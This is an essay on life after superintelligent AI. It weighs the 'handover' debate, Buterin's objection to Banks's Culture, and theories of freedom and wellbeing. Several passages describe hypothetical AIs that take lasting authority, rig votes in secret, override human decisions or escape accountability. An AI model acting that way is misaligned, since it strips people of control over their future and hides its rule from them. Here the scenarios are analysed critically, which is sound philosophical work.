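# Human control and human wellbeing in visions of life after superintelligent AI

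## The texts and the question that divides them

Artificial intelligence may one day far surpass people at almost every mental task, and several well-known authors have tried to describe how people would live afterwards. In the brighter accounts, disease is rare and goods are plentiful. The authors disagree about whether anything important would be lost if an AI kept everybody healthy, safe and content, but people no longer decided their common future. Some would consider that future a success, while others would consider it a defeat even if nobody living in it complained. The term "caretaker scenario" covers any future in which an AI holds power over people and keeps them alive, whether well or badly.

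Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of such systems, defines it slightly more strictly, as an AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. The essay also explains why many researchers expect AI to pass quickly through the human level. In the board game Go, for example, AI programs went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

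Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and conduct fit human intentions and values. If it fails badly, there may be no people left. But success would not settle whether people stay in control. An AI could aim for what is best for people, judge correctly what that is, and bring it about, while making every important decision without them. Most of what follows concerns that possibility.

### Four texts

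The oldest of the four main texts is *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) by Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The book describes twelve "aftermath scenarios" for the long-term future after AI reaches superintelligence, or could have reached it. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarised each in a line or two for the institute's website. In the "libertarian utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploads (minds that run on computers) and superintelligences live peacefully side by side thanks to property rights. In "conquerors", AI gets rid of humanity by a method that people do not understand. In three of the twelve, nobody builds a superintelligence, because a surveillance state bans the research, society goes back to a life like that of the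 Amish, or humanity destroys itself by other means first. Tegmark presented these as possibilities, and the institute invited readers to say which future they wanted.

Vitalik Buterin had a more practical purpose. He created Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain, when he was nineteen, and Fortune (2023) reported that his later essays had carried his influence well beyond cryptocurrency. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), an essay of about 10,000 words dated 27 November 2023, responded to a manifesto that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a month earlier. Andreessen championed technology, with markets and capitalism as the means of building it. Buterin agreed that technology had done enormous good, but he denied that the pursuit of profit alone would select the right technologies, and he proposed a strategy for choosing them. Rob Wiblin, who later interviewed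 him for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, remarked that the essay had won praise from two camps then at odds over AI, which he considered very rare.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the fear that people might lose control of advanced AI. In *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* (2024), he imagines, but does not predict, a "solved world" in which this danger has passed, technology is mature, government is good, and practical ends no longer require human effort. He asks what people would do with themselves there, and whether their lives could still have a purpose. The book is a work of philosophy, much of it written as lectures with an audience that interrupts.

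The last of the four texts is *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. Amodei had talked in public mostly about risks, and he wrote it because he thought people needed something to hope for as well as something to fear. The text describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right" in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he pictures as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It covers five areas: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning.

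Amodei asks what would still hold research back once intelligence was abundant. In biology, he points to the time cells and animals take to grow, the scarcity of good data, and the slowness of trials on people. He therefore rejects the idea that AI would transform the world within days. But he also thinks that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that more talent would bring such discoveries at least ten times as fast, so he expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. He says plainly that all of this is guesswork. The essay mixes forecast and hope, and it is not always easy to tell them apart.

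### Why the kind of work matters

Some apparent disagreements between these writers come from the form in which they wrote, since they were not all answering the same questions. Tegmark's list includes both an "enslaved god", a superintelligence that people confine and use, and a "protector god", which looks after people while hiding so well that many doubt it exists. Tegmark listed scenarios he thought worth considering, whether or not he would like to live in them, so readers have to look elsewhere for his preferences.

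Bostrom's premise of good government could be mistaken for a finding. He assumes it so that he can study purpose without interference from war, poverty or tyranny. This does not mean he thinks government is unimportant or easy to get right. It also does not mean he would accept rule by a machine, since "good government" does not specify who governs.

Amodei's essay needs a different caveat. It describes what happens if everything goes right without estimating how likely that is, and Amodei runs a company with a commercial interest in the technology he describes. Readers can also make too much of his passing remarks. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report for the news site Axios, cites his remark that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". Mills notes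 that this was one possible future economy among others, yet she lists it with the areas in which Amodei believes people would do best to step back. His mentioning a possibility is weaker evidence of what he wants than her list implies.

Buterin says both which futures he does not want and which are likely if nobody acts. Someone could share his preferences but reject his predictions, or the reverse, so the two need separate arguments. The texts also cover different periods. Amodei considers about a decade, while Tegmark and Bostrom consider how things stand once the change is over. A reader could consistently believe Amodei about the first ten years and share Buterin's fear of what comes after them.

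### What d/acc is

Of the four, Buterin comes closest to offering a programme, which he calls d/acc. The name plays on e/acc, short for "effective accelerationism", a movement that was gaining ground in 2023 and whose supporters want faster technological progress so that its benefits arrive sooner. Buterin has a good deal of sympathy for them. He thinks that regulators hold back drugs and vaccines for too long, and that even a decade's delay in technology would do great harm. But he disagrees with e/acc about which technologies to speed up, and favours those that help people defend themselves over those that make it easier to attack others. The "d" stands primarily for defence, but also for decentralisation, democracy and "differential". The last refers to differential technology development, an older idea from the effective altruism movement that society should bring protective technologies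 forward and discourage dangerous ones. His examples include cleaner indoor air, vaccines that people can make locally within a month of an outbreak, secure software, and tools that help users with opposing political views agree on what is false.

Buterin thinks defence and democracy belong together because people who can protect themselves have less need of a strong central power to protect them. He points to Switzerland, where mountains have long discouraged invaders, and where cantons and voters in frequent referendums decide much that central governments decide elsewhere. His distrust of concentrated power also grew out of an event in the month he wrote, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Buterin saw this as five unaccountable people making key decisions on secret information. He complained that far too many plans to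 save the world give a small group extreme power in the hope that it will use it wisely.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, found Buterin's view more sensible than e/acc, whose faith in "techno-capitalism" he thought totalising. But he noticed that Buterin, who says profit alone will not steer investment to the right places, does not really say what changes to markets would. This is a serious gap for a programme built on defence, because safety is often a public good that benefits everyone but that nobody has enough reason to pay for.

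Buterin is generally very reluctant to slow technology down, but he makes a major exception for AI. Critics of earlier inventions such as the printing press and the aeroplane turned out, on balance, to be wrong, but he thinks that record tells us little about AI. He regards AI as a new type of mind that could replace humans as the "apex species", much as humans overtook monkeys and multicellular life overtook single cells. He worries partly about extinction. Whatever its goal, a superintelligent AI would probably do better with more resources and with nobody able to threaten it, and people use resources and might threaten it. (Researchers call this tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate steps "instrumental convergence".) An AI that turned on humanity might leave no survivors, unlike a nuclear war or a pandemic. Buterin concedes that this is a speculative story with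 many steps, and claims only that it deserves some worry because it has stood up to more than ten years of criticism. He also fears that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people as little more than its pets.

### Why the question became urgent in late 2026

For some years this was a disagreement among books and essays. It became more pressing as people in the industry came to believe that superintelligence was close. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) contrasted the chatbots of 2024 with the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and noted that some people now expect that in under three years an AI will be able to destroy the world. In August 2026, Ball (2026) announced in *Introducing Intelligence Age* a team at OpenAI that would study how to restructure a free society so as to preserve individual rights and agency. On 11 November, Teslo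 (2026), a writer new to San Francisco, reported in *Handing over humanity* that many people there regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available. By then the idea was called "handover", which means deliberately giving an AI lasting authority over humanity's direction. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, dates his first account of its popularity to October. Developers then began using the word. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Mills reported on 25 November that rival executives were pushing back against a view she called common inside Anthropic. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge the same day, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. In early December, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz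 (2026) discussed the opponents of handover in *Being Against Handoverism*. He wrote that most AI companies and their leaders know handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan, and that the only alternative he knew of that was not at least as bad was not to build superintelligence.

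## What human control and wellbeing mean, and how they come apart

Critics of caretaker scenarios often complain that an AI would take away human agency. The word covers several things, and an AI could take some of them and leave the rest. One ruler might make every public decision but never meddle in private life, while another might hold elections and fix the results. Four separate questions help to tell such cases apart:

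- Do people have collective control? They have it if together they decide where their civilisation goes and can reverse what they decided.
- Do they have personal choice? They have it if each person decides how to live their own life.
- Do they have felt control? They have it if they believe that they decide, whether or not they do.
- Do they make a difference? A person does so if their actions bring about something that would not have happened, or that nobody would have done as well, without them.

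This report divides agency in this way to compare the four texts, because the answers can differ. None of the texts makes this division itself.

### How the four differ

Collective control consists of making decisions and being able to reverse them. An electorate that voted to abolish all future elections would lose its control after that decision, whereas one that leaves interest rates to officials keeps control for as long as it can replace them. People also need the practical means to use their legal rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who may legally vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. Personal choice likewise matters little to someone who lacks the means to act on it.

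People may well feel in control of their private lives but not of public affairs, or the reverse. Making a difference depends on what would have happened otherwise, so advances in AI can affect it in a way they don't affect the other kinds of control. If a machine cares for patients better than any nurse, a nurse makes less of a difference, even though she is still allowed to do everything she did before.

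Each of the four can exist without the other three. A devout town that governs itself by majority vote could have collective control and nothing else. Its members have voted for rules that fix everyone's trade, dress and marriage, they believe that God moves their hands when they vote, and their majorities are so large that no single member's efforts change anything. A resident of a rich protectorate, where a foreign governor runs all public business and ignores private life, may have only personal choice. He spends his days as he likes, but he is convinced that fate has already decided how, and machines would do anything he does just as well. A conscripted surgeon in a dictatorship makes a difference, because she saves patients nobody else could have saved, but she chose neither the war nor her post, and she knows it. A small child with a toy steering wheel in the back of a car has only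 the feeling of control.

### What losing control costs on three theories of wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, so they also disagree about what people would lose under a caretaker AI.

The simplest theory of wellbeing is that only pleasure and the absence of pain count. The University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine* quotes Jeremy Bentham as holding that pleasure is "the only good". On this theory, losing control is bad only if it feels bad. People might be bored, humiliated or anxious under an AI, and those feelings would count against its rule. Feeling in control could matter a great deal as a source of contentment, but actually having control would add nothing, so an AI that ruled in secret and kept everyone cheerful would do them no harm.

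Other philosophers hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Many people want to make decisions, not just feel as if they do, so being ruled in secret would harm them even if they never found out. Someone with no interest in politics would lose nothing if it disappeared. The theory has difficulty with desires that change to fit a person's circumstances. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised this objection about people in severe poverty. His examples, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, include a beggar and an overworked servant who accept their situation and so report little dissatisfaction. Under a caretaker AI, the wish to govern might similarly fade in only a generation or two. A defender of the theory can reply that only informed or unmanipulated desires count, but must then explain how manipulation differs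 from ordinary upbringing.

A third theory is that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. A typical list might include health, knowledge, friendship and achievement, and Sen's work gives reasons for adding control over one's own life. A person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally malnourished, but the one who fasts could have eaten. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) doubts the implication of standard economics that a consumer would lose nothing if every option disappeared except the one she was going to pick. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he imagines a young woman, Natasha, who would like to go out for the evening. If the authorities order her to go out, they violate her freedom even though she does what she would have done anyway.

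If control belongs on the list, it is part of wellbeing, and "control versus wellbeing" misdescribes the choice. Someone who turns down an AI's care to keep deciding for herself may be giving up some health for another part of a good life. But this depends on which kind of control is on the list. It is fairly easy to argue that personal choice and achievement belong there, since both shape a person's own days. It is harder to show that a share in governing a civilisation of billions is good for each person who has it. A caretaker AI that left people private freedom and worthwhile projects could therefore do well on many lists. Even if a list includes collective control, enough of the other items might outweigh it.

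### Experience, agency and unused power

The best-known test of whether feeling in control is enough is *The Experience Machine*, a short passage in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who can give anyone any experience by stimulating the brain. A customer floats in a tank, convinced that she is writing a great novel or making a friend, and wakes every two years to choose what comes next. Nozick asks readers whether they would plug in for life. He expects them to refuse, and he suggests three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone in the tank is "an indeterminate blob". They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

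He then adds machines to supply what the tank lacks. A "transformation machine" turns users into whatever sort of person they would like to be. A "result machine" produces in the world any result that they would have produced. The result machine is closest to a very capable AI, because its effects are real and the user does none of the work. Nozick finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these devices. In a second version, from 1989, he connects the point directly with control, saying that people want their choosing to be actual and free, "not merely the appearance of that".

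If readers are right to refuse the tank, the pleasure theory is at best incomplete, and feeling in control is not enough. The test has much less to do with collective control, because people in a caretaker scenario could still write real novels and have real friends. They would resemble the person in the tank only in their political life, and only if the AI hid its rule from them.

The main objection is that refusal may reveal more about the people who refuse than about what is valuable. They may dislike leaving the life they know, or distrust the machine despite the story's assurances, and experimenters have since tested for such effects. Nozick tried to rule out some of these reasons in 1989 by having friendly and trustworthy aliens run the machines. But even a steady refusal shows only what people want, and a believer in the pleasure theory can answer that people often want things that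 do them no good. Nozick replies that contact with reality is important whether or not anyone desires it, but a believer in the pleasure theory has no reason to accept that. The passage is also short enough to support several readings, and *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011), a chapter on the dispute, suggests that it may work as a kind of Rorschach test.

Nozick leaves it unclear whether the things that matter besides experience are good for the person or matter in some other way. Sen separates the two in his Dewey Lectures, published as Sen (1985), *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*. He considers people from the standpoints of wellbeing and agency, "neither of which can subsume the other". Agency concerns whatever goals a person has, including goals that have nothing to do with their own good. Someone who dies for a cause that then succeeds has achieved her goal, but it would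 be odd to say that her life went better for her. If Sen is right, people can defend self-government without proving that it makes them better off. They may have reason to want it even if it leaves them somewhat worse off.

A wider theory of wellbeing might close this gap. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, argues that it is good for people to realise the goals, activities and relationships with which they strongly identify. On this view, a committed democrat would be worse off if democracy ended, because she would lose something central to her life. Raibley acknowledges that self-sacrifice poses a difficulty for the view. If it is always good for people to realise their deepest values, a martyr seems to sacrifice less than people usually think.

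The political philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of life, in which people do well only if they achieve everything by their own active choice. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, defends Sen by distinguishing making a choice from having one's preference decide the outcome. Doctors who withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because she would have refused it respect her liberty, though she chooses nothing at the time. The police serve most people's liberty by preventing muggings, though hardly anyone directs the police. The distinction implies that people can be free without making every decision themselves. An AI could act for them, provided that it did what they preferred because they preferred it, and would have acted differently if their preferences had been different.

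Pettit, however, also requires that people's preferences prevail without depending on anybody's favour, which rules out many friendly AIs. If favour were enough, people could make themselves free by learning to flatter. He imagines an oil-rich potentate who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. The potentate brings in excellent teachers, subsidises helicopters for public use and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. He may not even mind if people decline his gifts. Pettit readily accepts that the subjects are far better off than before, but they have all this only because one man chooses to provide it, and for Pettit that makes them unfree "however probable it may be" that he will continue.

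Pettit calls this kind of freedom non-domination, a Roman idea. He told the magazine Persuasion that for the Romans, having a master was what made a person unfree. The standard example is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. Prospect's *Just freedom* recounts another from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald denies his wife Nora nothing, but she lives under his control. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) states Pettit's definition, that a person is free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has a power to interfere in it that she does not control. Interference is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for domination. If I give you the key to my drinks cabinet and make you promise to return it only 24 hours after I ask, you interfere with my drinking but do not dominate me, because you interfere on my terms.

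The kindly master shows that power can be objectionable even when nobody uses it. But Pettit's definition of freedom may be so demanding that nobody could ever be free. He requires an external check on the powerful, and their good will does not count as one. Simpson asks us to imagine three benevolent masters, none of whom can overpower the slave alone, though any two could together. The slave does what he wants, but only because they let him, so by Pettit's reasoning he is unfree. Everyone who lives among other people, including kings and generals, is in a similar position, since enough neighbours acting together could overpower anyone. The state can protect people from their neighbours, but then the citizens must be strong enough together to resist the state, which makes them strong enough to overpower any individual. Simpson concludes that freedom has to rest partly on civic virtue.

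A defender of Pettit can reply that domination is a relation between one will and another, and that a neighbour who would need unwilling accomplices cannot interfere at will. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) responds to Niko Kolodny's challenge to the role republicans give freedom from domination in deciding what the state should do. He also writes that contemporary versions of republicanism treat domination as a matter of degree, so it is less damaging to the theory that no one can escape domination entirely.

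Simpson's objection has less force in the case of a superintelligence that no coalition of people could resist than it has among neighbours. Such an AI needs no accomplices, so it is in the position of the original single master, and the reply that defends neighbours does not apply to it. But his conclusion also helps supporters of AI rule. If human freedom always depends partly on other people's good character, they can ask why it should not depend on an AI's. The most likely answer is that better neighbours usually resist a bad one, whereas people could not resist this AI.

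### Control for its own sake, and as insurance

People may want humanity to stay in control for quite different reasons. Some think self-government is good in itself, while others want protection in case the ruler turns out to be bad or mistaken. Sen finds the same contrast among economists who championed freedom. Milton Friedman defended it mainly for what it produces, its "fecundity", while James Buchanan thought that no general defence of democratic procedures could rest on their results.

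We can test why someone wants human control by supposing that the AI will certainly rule well forever. Anyone who wanted control only as insurance against bad rule should then give it up. Pettit's example of the potentate is a little ambiguous on this point. Pettit insists that the probability of continued kindness is irrelevant, so risk cannot be his only concern. But he also calls life under a kindly master "fragile good fortune", which sounds like a reason to want control as insurance.

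The value of control as insurance depends on four quantities that people often conflate. Let p be the chance that the ruler goes wrong, q the chance that people would notice in time and put things right, L the loss they would then avoid, and C the loss from staying in control, including mistakes that people make and a good AI would not. Control is worth keeping as insurance if p × q × L is greater than C. Suppose that one ruler in ten goes wrong and that people would catch half of the failures. Control is then worth keeping if L is more than twenty times C. When the possible loss is the whole human future, even a small p may be enough. But if people could not understand what the AI was doing, or could not stop it, q would be close to zero and control would give them almost no protection, even if they still held elections.

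The two reasons for human control also support different institutions. If people keep control as insurance, they mainly need to be able to inspect the machines' work, veto their decisions and dismiss them, and could leave nearly all daily decisions to them. Someone who values self-government for its own sake will probably want people to do a fair amount of the governing.

### A town and its river

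Suppose a town has to decide whether to dam its river. A dam would stop the spring floods and supply electricity, but it would submerge a valley where eleven families farm. The town might reach its decision in four ways. Suppose all four lead to the same dam and the same submerged farms, and differ only in who decides and how.

| How the town decides | Collective control | Personal choice | Felt control over the river | Making a difference |
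|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) It votes, with AI advice | Yes | As wide as the majority allows | Yes | Together yes, singly seldom |
| (b) An AI rules openly | No | As wide as the AI allows | No | Only if the AI heeds them |
| (c) A hidden AI steers the vote | No | Doubtful | Yes | Not on this question |
| (d) It votes, and the AI could override it | Only while the AI allows | As wide as the majority and the AI allow | Probably | While the AI holds back |

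In version (a) the town governs itself, but eleven families have been voted out of their homes by their neighbours. Collective control can thus reduce personal choice. The AI's advice harms neither, as long as the voters can question it and sometimes reject it. If they approved every recommendation because nobody could follow the reasoning any longer, they would still have the formal power to refuse but would rarely be able to use it well.

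The AI in version (b) might treat the farmers better than the majority did, by offering them land they liked just as much. It might also consult everyone and build the dam because most people wanted it. Their preference would then decide the matter in the sense Pettit takes from Sen, and the townspeople would affect the outcome through their views. But they would still depend on the AI continuing to care what they think, as the potentate's subjects depend on him.

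In version (c), residents hold meetings, hand out leaflets and vote, and the count is close, but nobody notices that the AI has arranged for the dam to win. Tegmark's "protector god" would have to rule in a similarly hidden way. Under the pleasure theory, (c) is exactly as good as (a) as long as the secret holds. Under a desire theory, (c) is a loss for voters who wanted to settle the question themselves. It is also a loss under any list theory that includes real control. The table marks personal choice as doubtful because an AI that can shape people's opinions about a dam could presumably also shape their opinions about whom to marry. A resident who spent the spring canvassing against the dam made no difference, since the AI would have offset whatever she did.

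Version (d) is the hardest to classify. Day to day it looks just like (a). The people vote, the AI carries out the result, and if they later vote to take the dam down, it does that too. A person who values taking part in decisions for its own sake may have little objection. On Pettit's view the town is unfree, because it has influence only as long as the AI allows it. Someone who values human control as insurance against an AI going bad should be at least as worried, since such an AI would override the very vote meant to stop it. But the AI's power to override votes might also protect the town from a disastrous one, which would partly offset that risk.

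Suppose instead that the town itself had appointed the AI in version (b) and could dismiss it at any time, and that the AI could not prevent its dismissal. The AI would make every decision about the river, but the town would still have collective control. Pettit would have no objection in principle, since the case is like that of the drinks cabinet. It also would not count as handover, which gives an AI lasting authority.

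## Why d/acc rejects a world in which AI looks after people

Buterin's fear that a friendly superintelligence would leave people as pets grew out of a question he asked for *My techno-optimism*. He asked others for a depiction, from science fiction or anywhere else, of a future with superintelligent AI that people would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, a civilisation invented by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks. Buterin rejected it even though its AIs are friendly and its people are in no danger of extinction, his other great worry about AI, so his objection was about control.

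Buterin does not say whom he asked or how many people answered, and his acquaintances probably read more science fiction than most. But *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) lists the technology executives Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman among those who say they like to read Banks's novels.

### The Culture and its Minds

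The series runs to ten books, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). Norman's doctoral thesis on them, *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, calls the Culture Banks's "personal utopia". In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) describes about thirty trillion people scattered across the galaxy, many of them living on ships and artificial habitats. Machines too simple to be conscious do the necessary work, and human labour has become a kind of hobby. Nobody fears hunger or disease. People can switch off pain, release drugs from glands in their heads, and change sex over about a year. Buterin adds that medicine could keep them alive indefinitely, though most live for only about 400 years, seemingly because they get bored.

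According to The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, a superintelligent AI called a Mind controls every function of its ship or habitat, which may house tens of billions of people, and monitors each of them to make sure they are content. Anyone can tell it to stop listening, and it appears to do so, at least for a while. *The Culture*, an encyclopedia article, mentions a vote over a war with a people called the Idirans, and a very small number of "Referrers", humans with unusually acute reasoning. Otherwise, the novels show few humans taking part in high-level decisions, and several characters wonder whether the Minds secretly steer the democracy.

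Banks saw that people might find such a life a little empty. He wrote that they hate to feel exploited, "but they also hate to feel useless". The Culture's remedy is Contact, its organisation for dealing with other civilisations. Contact's good works let citizens feel "vicariously useful". Many of the novels follow human agents sent on dangerous missions by Contact's covert branch, Special Circumstances.

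### From pawns to pets

Buterin grants that life in the Culture seems good. People are comfortable, healthy and well entertained, and they get on well with the Minds. But he objects that the Minds are "completely in charge" and that the human characters are their pawns. He quotes at length from *Against the Culture*, an essay by Gavin Leech, who points out that the humans who seem to be doing large and serious things are really working for an AI. Leech allows very few exceptions, such as Zakalwe, the mercenary in *Use of Weapons*, who can do immoral things that the Minds do not want to do. Literary critics have noticed the same pattern. Fetlińska, in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series*, quotes David Pattie's remark that the Minds play out the main plot of *Excession* over the heads of its human characters.

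Leech also worries that the citizens' own projects are inauthentic, because a machine could do almost anything better. A climber can order the Mind not to catch her if she falls, or delete the backup of her mind so that she really risks her life. She can leave for a less free civilisation, or join Contact and spread freedom to others. Buterin finds even the supposedly meaningful jobs implausible. He asked ChatGPT why the Minds, which could do everything themselves, would give these jobs to humans, and found its answers underwhelming. He concluded that it seems very hard to have a friendly world dominated by superintelligence in which humans are anything other than pets.

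His argument has four premises, which he does not list himself:

1. A superintelligent AI decides better than people about everything.
2. Where such an AI is in charge, what people do matters only by its leave.
3. People who live like that are living as pets, however comfortable they are.
4. A future in which people are pets is not one to aim for.

Buterin argues for only some of this. He more or less derives the AI's superiority from the meaning of the word "superintelligence", and adds that the AI would have more information than any human directing it. He spends most of his effort arguing that human actions would matter only if the AI allowed it, and his evidence is the novels. He does not defend the comparison with pets. He also doesn't explain why a pet's life is a bad thing to aim for, writing only "The world I don't want to see" and trusting readers to feel the same.

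### Better at what?

An AI could be better than any human at prediction, planning and persuasion without resolving what a civilisation should aim for. Two equally well-informed people may disagree about whether to settle other planets or leave them wild, and it isn't obvious that more intelligence would show which was right. If some questions have no best answer apart from what people choose, the AI cannot answer them better than people can. The definition of superintelligence therefore doesn't support the premise that the AI decides better "about everything".

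If the premise is true, though, it is a problem for Buterin, because the decisions people keep for themselves will tend to turn out worse. A commenter on Mowshowitz's blog argued that freedom is extremely useful but has no value of its own, so people should defer to something once it knows what they want better than they do. The commenter also asked whether opponents of AI rule fear that the ruler won't be benevolent, or whether they value freedom for itself.

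Buterin objects to the Minds that rule the Culture, even though they are about as benevolent as rulers could be. This suggests that he values human control for more than protection against a bad ruler. If so, he cannot rest his case on results alone. He has to hold that people have reason to decide for themselves even when someone else would decide better.

### Control and making a difference in the Culture

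The claim that human acts matter only because the AI allows them to combines two complaints, that people do not decide where their civilisation goes and that nothing they do makes a difference. Either complaint can hold without the other. Zakalwe makes a difference, because he does what the Minds will not, but he has no say in where the Culture is heading. A parliament that directed machines more capable than any of its members would have control, even though nobody needed its members' labour.

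The novels give mixed evidence about control. If the citizens really did decide whether to fight the Idirans, they had a say in one of the most important decisions a society can make. If the characters who doubt this are right, the vote was like the town's vote on its dam when a hidden AI steers the result. Banks thought a planned economy needs the "decisive participation of the mass of the citizenry" in setting its goals, but he said the Culture had gone beyond even a planned economy, and the stories show little participation of that kind. Another of Mowshowitz's readers, who likes the novels, complained that humans have no way to hold a Mind to account. If a group of Minds wants a war, as in *Excession*, no human can stop them, and if the ship *Grey Area* searches someone's mind without consent, the victim has no remedy. This lack of accountability seems to me the best version of the complaint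 about control, because it does not depend on how often the Minds misbehave.

*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (boristhebrave, 2025) is harsher than Buterin about whether people make a difference. It calls Special Circumstances a sham because the Minds could build avatars that would do the work better than any human agent in the books. If that is right, the agents only feel that they matter. Banks comes close to conceding this about everyone else when he writes that Contact lets people *feel* useful, and only vicariously.

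Novels are weak evidence about real futures, however. boristhebrave objects that anything interesting in Banks's novels happens outside the Culture, but a novelist would probably set his stories there anyway, because it is hard to build a plot around contented people. In his notes on Buterin's essay, Nielsen wonders how much a story's plausibility has to do with its truth. He writes that good stories are often false and that much of what is true makes a poor story. Buterin's inference needs only the fact that neither Banks nor ChatGPT gave him a convincing reason for the Minds to need people, but this shows only that such a reason is hard to think of.

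Nielsen objects more directly to Buterin's argument that humans who insisted on giving orders to superintelligent machines would lose out to those who did not, so it would be very hard to avoid becoming pets. Nielsen finds this plausible but points to chess. Computers have been vastly better than humans at this very competitive game for years, yet humans still run it, and no computer shows signs of taking over the world championship. People also still care a great deal about who wins, even though a machine would beat them all. But nobody's safety depends on a chess game, and players can agree to keep computers out, while governments and armies that face rivals may not be able to.

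### How much like pets?

The comparison with pets fits collective control in the Culture much better than it fits personal choice. A dog's owner decides what it eats, whether it breeds and often when it dies, but people in the Culture decide all of this for themselves. They can also reshape their bodies, send the Mind away or leave the Culture altogether, and in most respects they have more personal choice than anyone alive today. However, they may have little more say in the Culture's direction than a well-treated dog has in where its family moves.

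Another difference is that a dog cannot choose to become more like its owner, whereas Banks describes long periods when people of the Culture connected themselves extensively to machines. In the era of the novels they have gone back, "probably temporarily", to more traditional relations with machines, so some of their weakness next to the Minds may be a matter of fashion. To some extent, they seem free to merge with machines, which is Buterin's own preferred solution.

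Pettit's oil-rich potentate, whose subjects live well only as long as he chooses to provide for them, is a closer comparison than a pet owner. Someone who accepts Pettit's account of freedom can object to the Culture on those grounds without claiming that its people resemble animals. The word "pets" also suggests indignity, which probably explains much of its force, but Buterin gives no separate argument that such a life is undignified.

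### Happy pets, and people who need to be needed

Buterin does not rule out that people kept as pets by AI could be happy. He says the Culture's comforts look good only "from a superficial perspective", but he never suggests that the people there are secretly miserable. The closest thing to evidence that they are unhappy is that they tire of life after 400 years. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* thought that a civilisation able to solve almost any problem should treat this boredom as another problem to solve. If it succeeded, someone who believes the pleasure theory would have no remaining objection to the Culture.

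Buterin might do better with a desire theory of wellbeing, but Leech's essay makes this difficult. Leech quotes a line about the Culture saying that the Minds do not need the humans "and yet the humans need to be needed". He calls this a fine critique but thinks "only a small number of humans need to be needed", or need it enough to give up so many comforts. He observes that most people do not live on that scale. If he is right, most citizens of the Culture lose nothing they strongly want.

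The loss is still not negligible, because in a population of thirty trillion, one person in a million is thirty million people. If few citizens want to be needed, that may be because they grew up with Minds that did not need them, as Sen's overworked servant had learned not to expect much. But Leech seems to be talking about people in general, including those alive now, and anyone who thinks he underestimates them needs evidence that most people would give up comfort to matter.

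Buterin ends his essay with a possible further reason. He calls humans "the brightest star" because they are the only thing we know of that sometimes makes an earnest effort to care about the good and act on it. He writes that cats don't give up eating mice for ethical reasons, and that in about a billion years the Sun will make the Earth too hot for life without regard for anyone. This contrast with cats and the Sun explains why he wants humans to have a large influence on the far future. It gives much less reason for humans to rule instead of the Minds, who also care about the good and may act on it more reliably.

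So the last premise rests mainly on intuition. Many people share that intuition, but the essay contains little to persuade readers who don't.

Of the four questions about agency, Buterin seems to care most about collective control. The Culture gives people ample personal choice, and its missions make some of them feel that they matter, but neither satisfies him. He wants human beings to "actually retain meaningful agency over the world", which means much more than running their own lives. Making a difference comes second. His complaint that humans are pawns is partly about this, but he would presumably be much less troubled by a civilisation that set its own course while machines did all the work.

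### Are people pawns already?

Nielsen replies that the passage about pawns describes the present. He argues that forces much larger than any individual already dominate people to a considerable extent, and cites William Whyte's *The Organization Man*, a book about life inside large American organisations. He thinks it is sometimes reasonable to attribute agency to the system rather than to the people in it. His example, which he finds ironic, is that anyone who justifies building AI by asking what would happen if China got there first has "already ceded a lot of agency to a superhuman entity".

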